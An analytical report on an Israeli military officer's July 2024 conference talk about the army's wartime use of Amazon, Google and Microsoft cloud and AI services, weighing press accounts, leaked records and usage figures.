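# Colonel Racheli Dembinsky's July 2024 talk on the Israeli military's use of commercial cloud and AI

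## Who gave the talk, and what was the army's cloud before the war?

On 10 July 2024 Colonel Racheli Dembinsky, commander of the Israeli military's central computing unit, spoke to about 100 people from the army and the technology industry in Rishon Lezion, near Tel Aviv. She said that during the war in Gaza the army had turned to Amazon, Google and Microsoft for cloud computing and artificial intelligence. +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian publication, and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call obtained a recording. In a report on 4 August, which Responsible Statecraft also ran as *IDF using Amazon cloud to store intel on 'everyone' in Gaza*, they described the talk as the first public confirmation that the army was using such companies' services in the Gaza campaign.

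### Mamram and its commander

Dembinsky's unit was the Center of Computing and Information Systems, known as Mamram from its Hebrew initials. The army founded it in 1959 and installed its first computer, an American Philco mainframe, two years later. Mamram runs computing for every branch and for the general staff, and its servers host some software that directs fire. Urgent Communications' *IDF has rebuffed 3 billion cyberattacks since Oct. 7, colonel claims* describes it as essentially "the IT organization for Israel's military", which maintains and defends an intranet, cloud systems, data processing and public websites.

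In July 2024 Mamram was one of several units in Lotem, a technology formation under Brigadier General Yael Grossman. Mamram managed servers and platforms, while other Lotem units wrote much of the software that ran on them. *IDF Signal Corps* (Rosenne, 2026), an unofficial Hebrew history of the corps in the war, credits a unit called Maof with the army's live-video platform and another, Matzpen, with a battle-management system. Military intelligence is a separate directorate with its own technical units. Dembinsky was therefore very well placed to say how loaded the army's servers were and where the army got extra capacity, but probably knew less about what intelligence analysts did with it.

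She took command in 2023 and no longer holds the post. In December 2025 the army closed Lotem and divided its units between two new divisions. According to Rosenne, it promoted Dembinsky to brigadier general and put her in charge of Sfera, the division for spectrum and networks, which handles electronic warfare and communications "from the ground to space". Mamram joined the other new division, Bina, which covers information and artificial intelligence and also includes the army's computing school and several software units.

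Globes' *IDF restructures tech divisions*, published the day of the announcement, gives the same outline but calls Dembinsky a former commander of the "Military Intelligence and Defense Division", which matches none of the reports of her 2024 talk. She may have held another post between the talk and the announcement, but a mistranslation seems more likely.

By the end of 2025, Colonel Gilad Yavin commanded Mamram. He announced that the unit would build what he called an AI factory, with tens of thousands of graphics processors (the chips that train and run AI models) and infrastructure from "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out such computing power.

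### Two kinds of cloud

A cloud is a pool of computers, usually in a data centre, that many people use over a network. Users can get storage, processing power or ready-made software without knowing which machine supplies it. A cloud doesn't have to come from an outside company. An organisation with enough servers can build one for its own staff, as the Israeli army did.

In June 2017 the Defence Ministry completed a tender to move the army's computers from dozens of sites into central data centres. IAI's *MOD Directorate of Production and Procurement Announces the Winning Tender* (2017) called it the largest technology tender in the defence establishment's history. Until then, Mamram had built separate networks for separate units. Its commander in 2018, Colonel Talya Gazit, told a conference that the army would combine them into one system. The Jerusalem Post's *Mamram Commander* (2018) said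 this "operational cloud" was two or three years away.

The result is the internal operational cloud. The army owns the servers, keeps them on military premises and connects them to closed military networks. Soldiers use it to watch live video from drones, see where other forces are, and pass orders and targets. Grossman has described it as a stack, with data centres, clouds and encrypted mobile phones at the bottom, and above them the information and the command-and-control applications that use it. In a January 2026 article that Rosenne quotes, she wrote that the cloud has to keep headquarters and field forces connected even under load, damage or a break in communications.

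A public cloud works on the same principle, but a company owns it and rents it to anyone who pays. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure are the largest. Many customers share the machines in the company's data centres and ordinarily reach them over the internet. Dembinsky also called this the civilian cloud. "Public" means that anyone may rent it, not that customers can read one another's files.

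Capacity is the first difference between an internal cloud and a public one to affect an army at war. An internal cloud is limited to the equipment its owner has already bought and installed. Anatoly Kushnir, co-founder of Comm-IT, an Israeli firm that helps military units move to the public cloud, told +972 and Local Call that the army could wait months or even years for a new service it had to build itself. Storage also ran short, and before the war the army routinely deleted old material to make room for new. A public cloud customer can get more capacity by paying more. An Israeli security source in the Responsible Statecraft text gave round figures of another thousand dollars a month for ten servers and a million dollars for a thousand servers.

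But a customer has less control over data on a company's servers, because the company holds it, and an internet connection gives an attacker a possible way in that an isolated network does not. The strongest form of isolation is an air gap, where a network has no connection to the outside.

The line between the two clouds was already less clear than this before October 2023, because a company can sell software that runs on the customer's own machines. In 2022 Itai Binyamin, an AI specialist then working with Microsoft Azure, showed a group of Mamram graduates how Microsoft's AI tools could run on a customer's servers without an internet connection, using facial recognition on a news video as an example. Yossi Sariel, the commander of Unit 8200, the best-known unit in military intelligence, wanted to go further. In a 2021 book he proposed a special network on which the army's internal system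 and a public cloud could constantly exchange data, because only companies such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft could store everything his side collected.

Mamram's head at the time, whom Lappin, in *IDF Colonel*, identified only as Col. Y, gave a similar public account in March 2022. She said the unit developed its cloud platforms in its own data centres but had begun to adopt commercial companies' cloud systems as well. She called the result a hybrid and added that users did not need to know which kind of cloud they were on, so long as it was secure.

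Col. Y, an officer in Dembinsky's job, had acknowledged commercial cloud systems more than two years before the talk. But "cloud systems made by commercial companies" is Lappin's loose paraphrase of what she told him. It could mean rented space in Amazon's data centres, or it could mean a company's software on the army's machines, which is a much smaller step. She also wasn't speaking about a war. +972 and Local Call made the narrower claim that Dembinsky's talk was the first confirmation that the companies' services were in use in the fighting in Gaza, and the 2022 interview doesn't contradict that.

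Earlier wartime interviews had focused on the army's own systems. Grossman's interview with The Jerusalem Post in early 2024 covered running the war from secure phones and the army's "privately built clouds", including special ones her staff had set up to sort incoming audio, text, video and images. "Privately built" seems to mean built by the army for itself, though a reader could easily take it to mean built by private companies.

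### Nimbus, Microsoft and Sirius

The army could rent from Amazon and Google quickly because the Israeli state already had a contract with them. Project Nimbus began in early 2019 as a plan to move government computing to the public cloud. Israel's Government Procurement Administration's *Nimbus Tender* lists the Defence Ministry and the army among the project's partners, with the Finance Ministry leading. Nimbus covers cloud services, government policy on cloud use, help with migration, cost control, and a marketplace where ministries can buy other firms' software.

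AWS and Google won the tender in April 2021 and signed the contract in May. The tender is usually valued at $1.2 billion, or 4 billion shekels. The Times of Israel's *Google, AWS win $1.2 billion Israel tender for cloud services* gives that sum for the whole tender, whereas Globes' *Amazon and Google win Israel's Nimbus cloud tender* (2021) gives it as the estimated cost of building the cloud sites. Israel Hayom's *Israel signs $1B deal with Amazon, Google cloud services for public sector* (2021) said in its first sentence that the services were for the public sector and the military, and The Intercept (2024) later named both the Defence Ministry and the army as customers. The Intercept article also cited a government procurement document that requires two of Israel's leading state-owned weapons makers to use Amazon and Google for their cloud computing.

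Finance Ministry officials said in 2021 that some government data would stay off the cloud, and Israeli media reported that the army and the Defence Ministry would upload only unclassified material. People later judged Dembinsky's remarks against that expectation. It came from press reports, and the contract is confidential, so nobody outside can check whether any clause sets such a limit. Unclassified material could also still be sensitive. The Jerusalem Post's *Defense Ministry chooses Anjuna Security to secure sensitive data* is about software that the ministry picked for its own entry into the public cloud.

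The tender required the winners to put their data centres in Israel. Google opened its centres there in 2022 and Amazon followed in 2023, months before the war. Kushnir thought the location mattered a good deal because, with the servers under Israeli jurisdiction, even the more sensitive security bodies could store information without worrying about foreign courts. But this protection was incomplete, since The Jerusalem Post reported in late 2025 that Nimbus data was stored in Israel while most of the AI processing still happened abroad.

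That article also described a joint investigation by The Guardian, +972 and Local Call into leaked Nimbus documents. According to the investigation, Amazon and Google are not allowed to cut off Israel's access even if Israel breaks their terms of use, and they agreed to alert Israel through coded payments whenever they give its data to a foreign government. The Finance Ministry said the allegation that its suppliers were breaking the law was baseless, and declined to disclose the contract's terms.

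Microsoft unexpectedly lost the Nimbus contract in 2021. The government had relied on the company for years, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, called Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu while Microsoft was trying to reverse the decision. Microsoft continued to do business with the military because the Defence Ministry can also buy through its own tenders and through contracts older than Nimbus. Sources in the army and the arms industry told +972 and Local Call that Microsoft's Azure had long been Israel's main cloud provider and that its customers included units handling classified information.

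Accounts differ on how far that has changed. Kushnir described a "certain migration process" at the Defence Ministry towards Google and Amazon, which had sped up since the war began. But The Jerusalem Post wrote in late 2025 that the army was far from relying on Nimbus and still depended largely on Microsoft servers. These accounts could both be true if the migration started from a low base. Globes expected the new AI division to advance the migration by moving more work from Microsoft to Google and Amazon.

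Project Sirius is supposed to give the army a company-built cloud for its most secret systems, which neither Nimbus nor the older Microsoft contracts did. Colonel Avi Dadon, who ran the Defence Ministry's purchasing until 2023, described Sirius to +972 and Local Call as a private, air-gapped cloud for the army and the ministry alone, and said discussions about it had gone on for more than a decade. Security sources said it would use the big cloud companies' infrastructure but have no connection to the internet.

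In May 2024 the army advertised for a specialist to transfer systems to the public cloud under Nimbus and prepare "core, operational systems" for the security cloud under Sirius. So two months before Dembinsky spoke, the army was planning to move operational systems onto company-built but isolated infrastructure. As of August 2024 no company had signed a Sirius contract, and it is unclear from public reporting whether one has since.

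### The conference

Dembinsky gave her talk at IT for IDF, an annual conference on military computing and security organised by the Israeli trade outlet People and Computers. The 2024 conference ran from 8 a.m. to 2 p.m. at Lago Events in Rishon Lezion. People and Computers' *Past Conferences* lists two other events the firm held there during the same hours, one on smart cities and one on business software. IT for IDF was a routine trade event attended by suppliers and their military customers.

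404 Media's *Google Cloud Listed, Then Removed as Sponsor of Israeli Military Tech Conference* (2024) gives the fullest description of the event. The sponsors listed on the conference website included Nokia, Dell Technologies and many Israeli companies. Google Cloud's logo also appeared there until shortly before the conference. The organisers worked with an association that commemorates the fallen soldiers of the army's communications and computing corps. The association later published Rosenne's history.

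The programme consisted of ten-minute presentations by serving and former officers and by technology executives, several of them about AI and cloud computing in the war. One presentation, by Colonel Eli Birenbaum of Matzpen, was marked as subject to approval by an army spokesperson. The Hebrew title of Dembinsky's talk translates as "The IDF's cloud platforms and computing centers in 'Operation Iron Swords'". Iron Swords was the army's name for the war at the time.

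## What did Dembinsky say, and how do the accounts of it differ?

Dembinsky first described the army's own cloud, which soldiers had come to depend on, then the weeks in which it ran short of capacity, and finally the decision to rent more from commercial cloud companies. No single account covers all of this. +972 and Local Call, which had the recording, give the order of her argument in the text that Responsible Statecraft ran. All Israel News' *IDF has fended off more than three billion cyberattacks since Oct 7* has the longest quotations about the overload. 404 Media translated part of a report that the conference organiser, People and Computers, published on its site.

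### From the army's cloud to the civilian one

She first said that Mamram already had an "operational cloud" on military servers, and called it a "weapons platform". It hosted applications for marking bombing targets, a portal for live drone footage, and systems for fire, command and control. The portal is evidently Z-Tube, the army's video site, which dates from 2017. Another application on the same cloud, MapIt, lets soldiers mark targets on a shared map. Rosenne quotes a Mamram network officer as saying that without the cloud, soldiers in the field would be holding a useless device.

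On the morning of 7 October 2023, when the war began, a phone call made Dembinsky think the alert system had malfunctioned. She soon understood that it was an attack, put on her uniform and drove to the base. The army called up 300,000 reservists within 48 hours, and Grossman, her superior at Lotem, later said that the organisation her systems supported had tripled in size within days. Many of the reservists needed access to military software.

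Dembinsky said the influx produced several peaks in use. She called one "reasonable", while another, on 27 October, brought what she called an extraordinary number of users. In All Israel News' translation, she says this was the eve of the ground incursion into Gaza, but Rosenne dates the start of the ground operation to 27 October itself. Either way, the system was under its greatest strain just as the army was sending divisions into Gaza.

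By then, she said, Mamram was allocating computing resources "at 120% capacity". Hardware can't run at more than 100% of its capacity, so the figure probably describes resources promised to users rather than resources in use. Operators of shared servers often divide each machine into several virtual ones and allot them more memory or processor time in total than the machine has, because users rarely all need their full share at once. At 120%, Mamram would have promised a fifth more than it owned. When everyone is working at the same time, tasks have to wait and the system slows down, which fits the "overloads and slowdowns" she mentioned next. But she doesn't define the figure in any of the accounts.

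Mamram first tried to solve the problem with its own equipment. It rationed computing and storage and added servers to its data centres, including every spare server in the army's warehouses. It also set up another data centre. Rosenne counts the new computing centres among the signal corps' most important work in the war and credits the army's encryption and security unit with the technical solutions behind them.

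The two fullest accounts differ here. In All Israel News' quotation, "This wasn't enough" refers to the rationing and the added servers, and the quotation ends with the extra data centre. In +972 and Local Call's version, the data centre wasn't enough either, and the army decided it had to "go outside, to the civilian world". The accounts don't contradict each other, but someone who read only All Israel News would conclude that the army had got through the overload with its own machines. That article's closest reference to a commercial supplier is Dembinsky's remark that "the industry assisted us" in the first days, which could mean any contractor.

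Dembinsky said the first advantage of going outside was capacity, since the army could buy unlimited storage and processing at the click of a button without having to house the servers. People and Computers, in 404 Media's translation, reports a longer list of advantages: computing power that could grow almost without limit, strong cyber defences, "additional effectiveness", a very wide choice of services, and tools for big data and AI. She concluded that the army had moved to the civilian cloud for these reasons, and had done so "responsibly and cautiously".

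Brigadier General Yossi Karadi, then the army's chief communications officer, made a similar argument in remarks that the trade newsletter *Daily Maily* published on the day of the talk and that Rosenne reproduces. Karadi wanted the army to use more civilian technology, with minimal adaptation, and to do less of its own research and development. He called faster use of civilian capabilities the main source of flexibility in cloud and mobile computing. He named no companies in that passage, but his remarks make it unlikely that Dembinsky revealed something by accident, because they show that senior officers were willing to defend the policy of turning to civilian technology in public.

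### AI and "operational effectiveness"

+972 and Local Call report that Dembinsky called the companies' AI capabilities the "most important" advantage of their clouds. They quote her on the "crazy wealth of services, big data and AI", and on having reached a point where "our systems really need it". People and Computers gives the first phrase as an "incredible wealth of services", followed by big data and AI. The two versions are almost certainly translations of the same Hebrew sentence.

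The accounts differ over how much weight she gave to AI. The organiser's list puts AI last, after capacity and cyber defence, but doesn't rank the items. +972 and Local Call could hear her emphasis, so their version deserves more trust on this point. However, the only words they quote for the ranking are "most important", which the reporters apply to AI in their own words. The next sentence they quote groups AI with services and big data, so she may have meant all three. She was also talking about what the army's systems needed, and did not name an AI product that the army was using or a task that it performed.

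The claim that people have quoted most is that the army gained "very significant operational effectiveness" in Gaza. It exists in three versions:

- +972 and Local Call credit the gain to working with the cloud companies, and treat it as something already achieved.
- People and Computers lists "additional effectiveness" among the reasons for moving to the public cloud, which could equally be a benefit the army was hoping for.
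- The Associated Press, in February 2025, credited the effectiveness to AI.

The first account has the best support, because it rests on the recording and keeps the broad wording. The third probably came about because the sentence about effectiveness directly follows the passage about AI in the August article. But "working with these companies" also covers plain storage and rented servers, and the overload Dembinsky had just described was a shortage of storage and servers. The Associated Press version therefore presents a remark about several services as a finding about AI alone.

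The phrase "operational effectiveness" was also something of a stock expression. It appeared in the title of Colonel Eli Birenbaum's talk at the same conference, and in the title of a People and Computers article about Grossman that September. Officers in these units used it for whatever technology was supposed to do for the forces. Dembinsky may well have had particular operations in mind, but the phrase alone isn't evidence that anybody had measured a result.

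### Combat records and the "first digital war"

In the recording, Dembinsky also said that since October the army had been working to "safeguard, save, and store all the combat materials". This was a change from the routine deletions before the war. In the remark as +972 and Local Call report it, she does not say where the army kept the material. A separate security source attributed the extra storage space to the public cloud companies.

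Karadi had explained some of the thinking behind this in April 2024. In the past, he said, the army did not keep radio conversations with a company of soldiers. Now it kept all of this traffic, turned it into data and built systems to analyse it. Z-Tube also stores video, so soldiers can replay any footage broadcast on it. "Combat materials" could include both the radio traffic and the video, and much of this would have been on Mamram's own servers.

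She also called the fighting in Gaza "the first digital war". +972 and Local Call considered this an exaggeration, because the army had already used digital systems in its 2021 offensive there. The description is more defensible as a claim about scale. Rosenne writes that the ground forces' main digital battle-management system, known by its Hebrew initials as Tzayad, had never before been used across all the manoeuvring units, and that engineers had to correct and improve it during the fighting. According to Karadi, the chief of staff called an urgent meeting shortly before the ground operation to ask whether the system would work.

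### The companies' names and logos

The logos of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure each appeared twice in Dembinsky's slides. Separately, the conference website briefly displayed the Google Cloud logo among its sponsors.

A supplier's logo on a customer's slide is fairly weak evidence. Speakers use logos to show whom they buy from, but also to illustrate a market or a plan, and they don't need a contract or the company's approval to do it. The slides alone could not establish that all three companies were supplying the army during the war, let alone what each supplied.

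The August article quotes Dembinsky on "the civilian world" and reports her remarks on major technology firms, but it takes the three companies' names from her slides. The People and Computers report, published a month earlier, is stronger evidence that she named them as providers her unit used. In 404 Media's translation, she said that since the war began her unit had "utilized public cloud providers AWS, Google Cloud, and Microsoft". The logos on her slides confirm that the organiser's reporter heard her correctly.

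404 Media published that passage on 11 July, the day after the talk, in an article mostly about the sponsor logo. The newspaper Haaretz published its article on 12 July. A summary of that article, Yaron (2024), in *IDF Computer Systems Targeted by Billions of Cyberattacks during War*, says that Mamram came to rely more on civilian cloud systems by working with "companies such as Google and Amazon". The summary leaves out Microsoft and describes Nimbus as the army's project, although Nimbus is a contract for the whole government.

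So the suppliers' names were in print, in Hebrew and English, more than three weeks before 4 August. +972 and Local Call wrote that Dembinsky had confirmed the army's use of these companies "publicly for the first time". That description fits her talk, but their article was not the first to name the companies. From the recording, they added the emphasis on AI, the strong wording about effectiveness, the slides and the remark about combat records. The rest of the article came from their own sources. *Amazon, Google & Microsoft fuel Israeli military aggression* (Abraham, 2024) gives the article's headline as beginning with "Order from Amazon", which echoes a user of an intelligence system rather than Dembinsky.

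### "A weapon in every sense of the word"

404 Media reported that Dembinsky had called the army's cloud computing "a weapon in every sense of the word". The article is about Google, and the sentence after the quote lists Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so readers could easily think she was describing their products. Critics of the companies later used the phrase to describe those products.

Dembinsky was much more likely to have been calling the army's own cloud a "weapons platform" than the companies' services. +972 and Local Call, working from the recording, apply the phrase specifically to the internal system and then give the applications that made it a weapons platform. She used the phrase at the start of the talk, before she discussed the overload or the companies. 404 Media's wording fits this order, applying the phrase to "the IDF's cloud computing" and then reporting that she "also"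 spoke about public cloud providers. In the same passage, she called the companies' services the civilian cloud.

Her colleagues were already using the expression. In May 2024 People and Computers quoted Brigadier General Aviad Dagan, who later headed the army's computing directorate, as saying that data in the army was now a weapon in every respect and cost less than an F-35 fighter. Dagan meant that commanders who combined their information well could decide faster and choose better targets. Rosenne titles the section of his book that quotes Dagan "Information is a weapon".

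The phrase was less metaphorical for Dembinsky's cloud than for data in general, because a strike can depend on the cloud even though it doesn't fire anything. When the army was preparing air strikes on the Houthis in Yemen in May 2025, a team at Mamram had to keep the target bank, MapIt and Z-Tube available to the air force, the navy and military intelligence at once. A few hours before take-off, the team found a communications fault that could have made the video from some of the aircraft less accurate. It finished the repair 45 minutes before the planned start.

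Some doubt remains because 404 Media quotes the phrase without the surrounding Hebrew sentence. "Weapons platform" and "a weapon in every sense of the word" could be two translations of one remark or two separate remarks. In principle, the second could have covered both kinds of cloud. No published account applies it to the companies' services alone.

### Three billion cyberattacks

Much of the July coverage led instead with Dembinsky's statement that attempted cyberattacks on the army had reached 3 billion since the start of the war and that the army had blocked them all. All Israel News and Urgent Communications put the number in their headlines, and The Record, a cybersecurity news site, mentioned it in an article on attacks against Israeli organisations.

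The number works out at nearly 11 million attempts a day, or about 125 a second. Only automatic counting could produce such a total, and it probably includes many trivial events, such as automated scans for open network entry points. The Palestine Chronicle's *Starting October 7* quotes Haaretz as noting that she "did not specify the types or risk levels" of the attacks. Without those details, the figure gives very little idea of the danger to the army's systems.

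The accounts also differ on what the attackers targeted. Yaron's summary refers to the army's computer systems in general, while The Record and The Palestine Chronicle refer to its operational cloud. In both versions the target was the army's own computing, so the number is not evidence of how secure its data was with Amazon, Google or Microsoft.

The claim of complete success also became stronger in some versions. According to Yaron, Dembinsky said that the attacks had never put the army's systems out of service. All Israel News reported that they had done no damage to any computer system, which is a larger claim, since an intruder can copy files without shutting anything down. Rosenne writes that during the ground campaign Hamas captured and broke into some of the modified smartphones that soldiers used for maps and locations. The army therefore kept those devices off its main battle-management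 system. This doesn't disprove what she said about attacks on the cloud, but it means that "all foiled" was not true of all the digital equipment the army took into Gaza.

### What she left out

Dembinsky gave a date and a percentage for the overload and a total for the cyberattacks, but the accounts contain no figures for the commercial cloud. She did not specify which services the army had bought or how they had helped, and no account reports her saying what they cost, how the work was divided among the three companies, or which units used them. Her ten-minute slot at a trade conference left little time for such detail, and much of it was presumably secret.

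The timing is also vague. She placed the rationing and the extra servers in the first weeks of the war, and the military turned to the companies after these proved insufficient. That suggests late October 2023 or later, but she is not on record giving a date for the first purchase or for the first time a military system ran on a company's servers.

It is also unclear under which agreements the army bought these services. Yaron's summary connects Google and Amazon with Nimbus, though this may be the newspaper's explanation and not Dembinsky's. Microsoft had lost the Nimbus tender, so the army must have bought at least Microsoft's services under some other agreement.

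## Does other evidence bear out what she said?

Dembinsky said that the army used the companies' services in the war, that AI was the most important thing it got from them, and that the gain in effectiveness was large. Leaked records and Microsoft's statements have since confirmed that the army used such services. The records also show that its use of AI grew much faster than its use of storage, which gives some support to her emphasis on AI. But nobody has published a measurement of how the services affected the army's effectiveness in Gaza.

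### Use of the companies' services

The evidence is strongest for Microsoft. In January 2025 +972 Magazine's *Leaked documents expose deep ties between Israeli army and Microsoft* described commercial records from the Defence Ministry and files from Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary, which the magazine had examined with Local Call and The Guardian. Dozens of army units had bought Azure services. They included Ofek, the air force unit that manages the bank of potential targets; Matzpen, the software unit in Lotem; Sapir, which maintains military intelligence's computing infrastructure; and the army's legal corps.

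Between October 2023 and June 2024 the ministry also paid Microsoft $10 million for 19,000 hours of engineering support, or about $526 an hour. An intelligence officer who had worked with Azure staff before the war said those staff were practically part of his unit.

In May 2025, ten months after Dembinsky's talk, Microsoft (2025) publicly confirmed that it supplied the ministry with software, professional services, cloud services and AI, including translation. It had also given the Israeli government emergency help in finding hostages in the weeks after 7 October, approving some requests and refusing others. An Associated Press report in Fortune called the statement apparently the company's first public acknowledgement of its deep involvement in the war. Shehadi (2026), in *Revealed*, reported on documents showing a $125 million contract that Microsoft signed with Israel in 2024, though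 the company did not confirm which services it covered.

In January 2025 the Washington Post reported on documents about Google as well, but these are less informative about how much the army used. According to Middle East Eye's *Google facilitated AI tools for Israeli military during war on Gaza*, Google handled Defence Ministry requests for more access to its AI tools from the start of the war, and an employee in its cloud division escalated them within the company. Such requests are weaker evidence of use than records of consumption. JNS, a news agency that also summarised the Post's findings, names the tools as Vertex, Google's platform for building and running AI models, and Gemini, its family of language models. Google didn't release Gemini until December 2023, so the army can't have had it in the first weeks of the war.

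### Surveillance data on Amazon's servers

For Amazon, the main evidence comes from people who worked with its services. +972 and Local Call spoke to seven intelligence officials who had been involved in the war since the ground invasion, and to sources in the Defence Ministry, the arms industry and all three cloud companies. The text Responsible Statecraft ran names a few, including Kushnir and Dadon, but most are anonymous. Interviews like these are better evidence of how people used a system than of how much it mattered, because each official saw only part of the war, and readers can't tell whether the "three sources" behind one claim are also the three behind the next.

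The main finding was that military intelligence kept surveillance data on Gaza's population on Amazon's servers. The system existed by the end of 2022, but the army hadn't considered it particularly operational before the war. Its advantage was its size, since the army was collecting billions of audio files, more than its own servers could hold. When an officer became interested in someone new, the army's servers might have nothing on him because nobody had marked him as a surveillance target, but the Amazon system had information on everyone. One user worked with two screens, one connected to the army's private systems and the other to AWS, and described placing "orders from Amazon". Officers then sent the data they ordered to a closed military network.

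Three sources who took part in attacks said the army had used the system in a number of cases for "supplementary information" before airstrikes on suspected militants. Some of those strikes killed many civilians. In the one case the article describes in any detail, however, the army decided not to attack. It had located a senior member of Hamas's military wing in a large building with hundreds of refugees and sick people inside, and an officer used AWS to find out who was there. The army called off the strike because it didn't know where in the building the man was and feared more damage to Israel's image.

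Defence sources considered the intelligence on AWS "negligible" in operational terms compared with what the army kept on its internal systems. That judgement is fairly credible because the reporters printed it even though it weakened their story. It doesn't refute Dembinsky's claim of "very significant operational effectiveness", since the sources were talking about one body of intelligence data held with one company, while she was talking about everything the army got from several companies. It does count against the idea that the Amazon system was a large part of the gain.

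### The army's comment

The army told +972 and Local Call that it had not moved the classified information and attack systems on its internal cloud to the companies' public clouds. This can be true even if the investigation is right, because military intelligence may have sent its bulk recordings straight to Amazon without ever storing them on the internal cloud. Kushnir similarly said that the most secret material and the operational side were not on the civilian cloud, but some intelligence was. Some security sources also thought that raw surveillance data wasn't very sensitive until analysts turned it into targets. One source said the army had considered moving an overloaded intelligence system, the basis for many attacks in Gaza, to a public cloud, but the article doesn't report that it did so.

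In January 2025, +972 Magazine quoted a broader version of the comment, that the army's classified information "is not transferred to civilian providers". This version is harder to accept, because it can be true only if the army does not count recordings of a whole population's phone calls as classified. That is possible, but in the reporters' paraphrase of Sariel's 2021 book, the information that only the big cloud companies could store was secret. The narrow version is therefore probably true, and the broad one is doubtful.

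Neither version covers company software that the army runs inside its own closed networks. About a third of the purchases in the leaked Microsoft records were for air-gapped systems. Colonel Assaf Navot, a former senior army computing officer who now heads Comm-IT's defence division, told +972 and Local Call that the challenge was to bring the "brain" of the civilian cloud into the army's systems "without it living outside". An attack system could use a company's AI inside the army's networks without sending any data out, and the army's comment would still be accurate.

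### Was AI the main gain?

Two sets of figures describe the army's use of Microsoft's services, one from the leaked records and the other from *Israel's use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions* (Mednick, Burke and Biesecker, 2025). The latter, an Associated Press investigation, drew on internal company data and interviews with Israeli officials and company employees.

| Service | +972 Magazine | Mednick and colleagues |
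|---|---|---|
| AI | 7 times the pre-war month in October 2023, and 64 times by March 2024 | Nearly 200 times the level just before 7 October, in March 2024 |
| Storage | Average for the first six months of the war 60% above the previous four months | Doubled by July 2024, to more than 13.6 petabytes |
| Servers | No figure | Up almost two-thirds in the first two months |

The storage figures are roughly consistent, since a 60% increase in the average over six months could become a doubling by July. The AI figures for the same month are further apart, at 64 times and nearly 200 times their starting points. Those starting points differ, and when a starting point is very low, a small change in it greatly changes the multiple. The two sets of figures may also cover different services.

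AI clearly grew much faster than storage in both sets, but storage may still have grown more in absolute terms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that before the war the army spent $1,000 a month on AI and $1 million on storage. A 64-fold increase in AI would add $63,000 a month, while a 60% increase in storage would add $600,000. Neither article gives the army's total consumption of AI, so the actual increases can't be compared.

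The timing is better evidence for Dembinsky's emphasis. The army's use of AI grew about ninefold between October 2023 and March 2024. If the army had only needed somewhere to put the work that overloaded its servers in October, its use of AI should have levelled off once it had enough capacity. Soldiers were evidently finding more uses for AI after the emergency.

In the first year of the war, translation made up about half of the army's average monthly use of Microsoft's AI services, and OpenAI's GPT-4 made up about a quarter. The army also bought tools to transcribe speech and analyse documents. An intelligence officer told Mednick and colleagues that the army used Azure to transcribe and translate phone calls, texts and audio messages gathered through mass surveillance. He could search the resulting text for people giving each other directions, for example, or for a conversation between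 two people in a 50-page document. He could then check what he found against the army's own AI systems to work out a location.

This kind of work needs storage for the recordings and AI to transcribe them, because billions of recordings are of little use if people have to listen to them one by one. Dadon, speaking from the buyer's side, said the army collects billions of apparently uninteresting details about a person and may then have five minutes to combine them into a place and a time.

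The intelligence officials who spoke about Amazon mostly praised its endless storage, although one recalled superiors arguing that the army didn't need to develop its own speech-to-text tools because the cloud companies already had good ones. AI may well have been the most important gain for intelligence units with huge amounts of Arabic audio. For the army as a whole, the evidence doesn't separate the benefits of AI from those of the storage and computing power that came with it.

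### How large was the gain in effectiveness?

Usage figures show that the army bought a service and how quickly its consumption grew. They are also weak evidence of some benefit, because people seldom use a tool more and more if it does nothing for them. But they don't measure what the tools achieved, which is what "effectiveness" means. The leaked records don't specify what the units did with the tools.

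Part of the growth probably reflects the size of the wartime army. A security source told +972 and Local Call that one intelligence system had crashed because it had 30 times more users than before. If the number of people using Azure's AI grew by as much, a 64-fold increase in use would mean that average use per person only about doubled. Use of GPT-4 rose 20-fold from October, but the army had only started buying it in August 2023, so consumption might have climbed steeply even in peacetime.

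Heavier use can also produce more mistakes. One intelligence officer told Mednick and colleagues that he had seen targeting errors based on incorrect machine translations from Arabic to Hebrew. The army says someone who knows Arabic is supposed to check translations. OpenAI has acknowledged that Whisper, its transcription and translation model, can produce text that nobody said, though the records don't establish that the army used Whisper.

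The army told the Associated Press that AI tools "make more targets faster, but not at the expense of accuracy" and had often helped to minimise civilian casualties. But it declined to answer detailed questions about commercial products, and it has targeting systems that it built itself, so its statement can't be taken as an assessment of Amazon, Google or Microsoft products. +972 and Local Call could not confirm whether cloud companies had helped to develop the best known of the army's own systems, Lavender, which compiled a list of suspected militants for the army to attack.

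Grossman came closer to supporting Dembinsky in a May 2024 podcast, when she said that reliance on civilian technologies had made possible a "crazy leap in a short period of time". But she was responsible for the same policy. The companies also had reasons to want a success. Dadon called having the Israeli army as a customer "the strongest marketing" a cloud company could get.

Better evidence would compare similar units with and without the companies' tools, or the same unit before and after getting them, using measures such as the time taken to identify a target and the number of wrong identifications. Even then, it would be difficult to attribute any improvement to the three companies on Dembinsky's slides, because the army was also using equipment or software from Cisco, Dell, Red Hat and Palantir, and adding its own servers. It seems very likely that the services helped, but how much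 is unknown.

### Microsoft's reviews

Microsoft reviewed its dealings with the ministry twice in 2025. For the first review, the company and an outside firm interviewed dozens of employees and examined documents. In May Microsoft reported that it had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza or that the ministry had broken its terms of service. It also said that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers, or what the Israeli government did on other companies' clouds. For the same reason, it probably could not see the air-gapped systems in the leaked records.

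On 6 August The Guardian reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military unit, was using Azure to store phone calls from the mass surveillance of Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation into Israel's military use* (2026) summarises the findings. The unit had reportedly stored millions of calls a day in a segregated area of Azure since 2022, and intelligence sources said that officers had used them to prepare airstrikes. According to leaked documents, 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data was held in the Netherlands and a smaller amount in Ireland, though it was unclear how much of it belonged to Unit 8200.

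That is 11.5 petabytes. The Associated Press reported that the army stored 13.6 petabytes with Microsoft in total in July 2024, so most of that data may have been outside Israel, although Kushnir valued Israeli jurisdiction.

These findings also make it less clear that Amazon alone held the army's surveillance data. In 2024 a source had told +972 and Local Call that the data was supposed to be stored on Azure but that Amazon had offered a better price. By January 2025 two sources in Unit 8200 had said that military intelligence bought storage and AI from Azure for gathering intelligence, and three others in the unit had said the same of AWS. Most likely Microsoft and Amazon each held some of the data.

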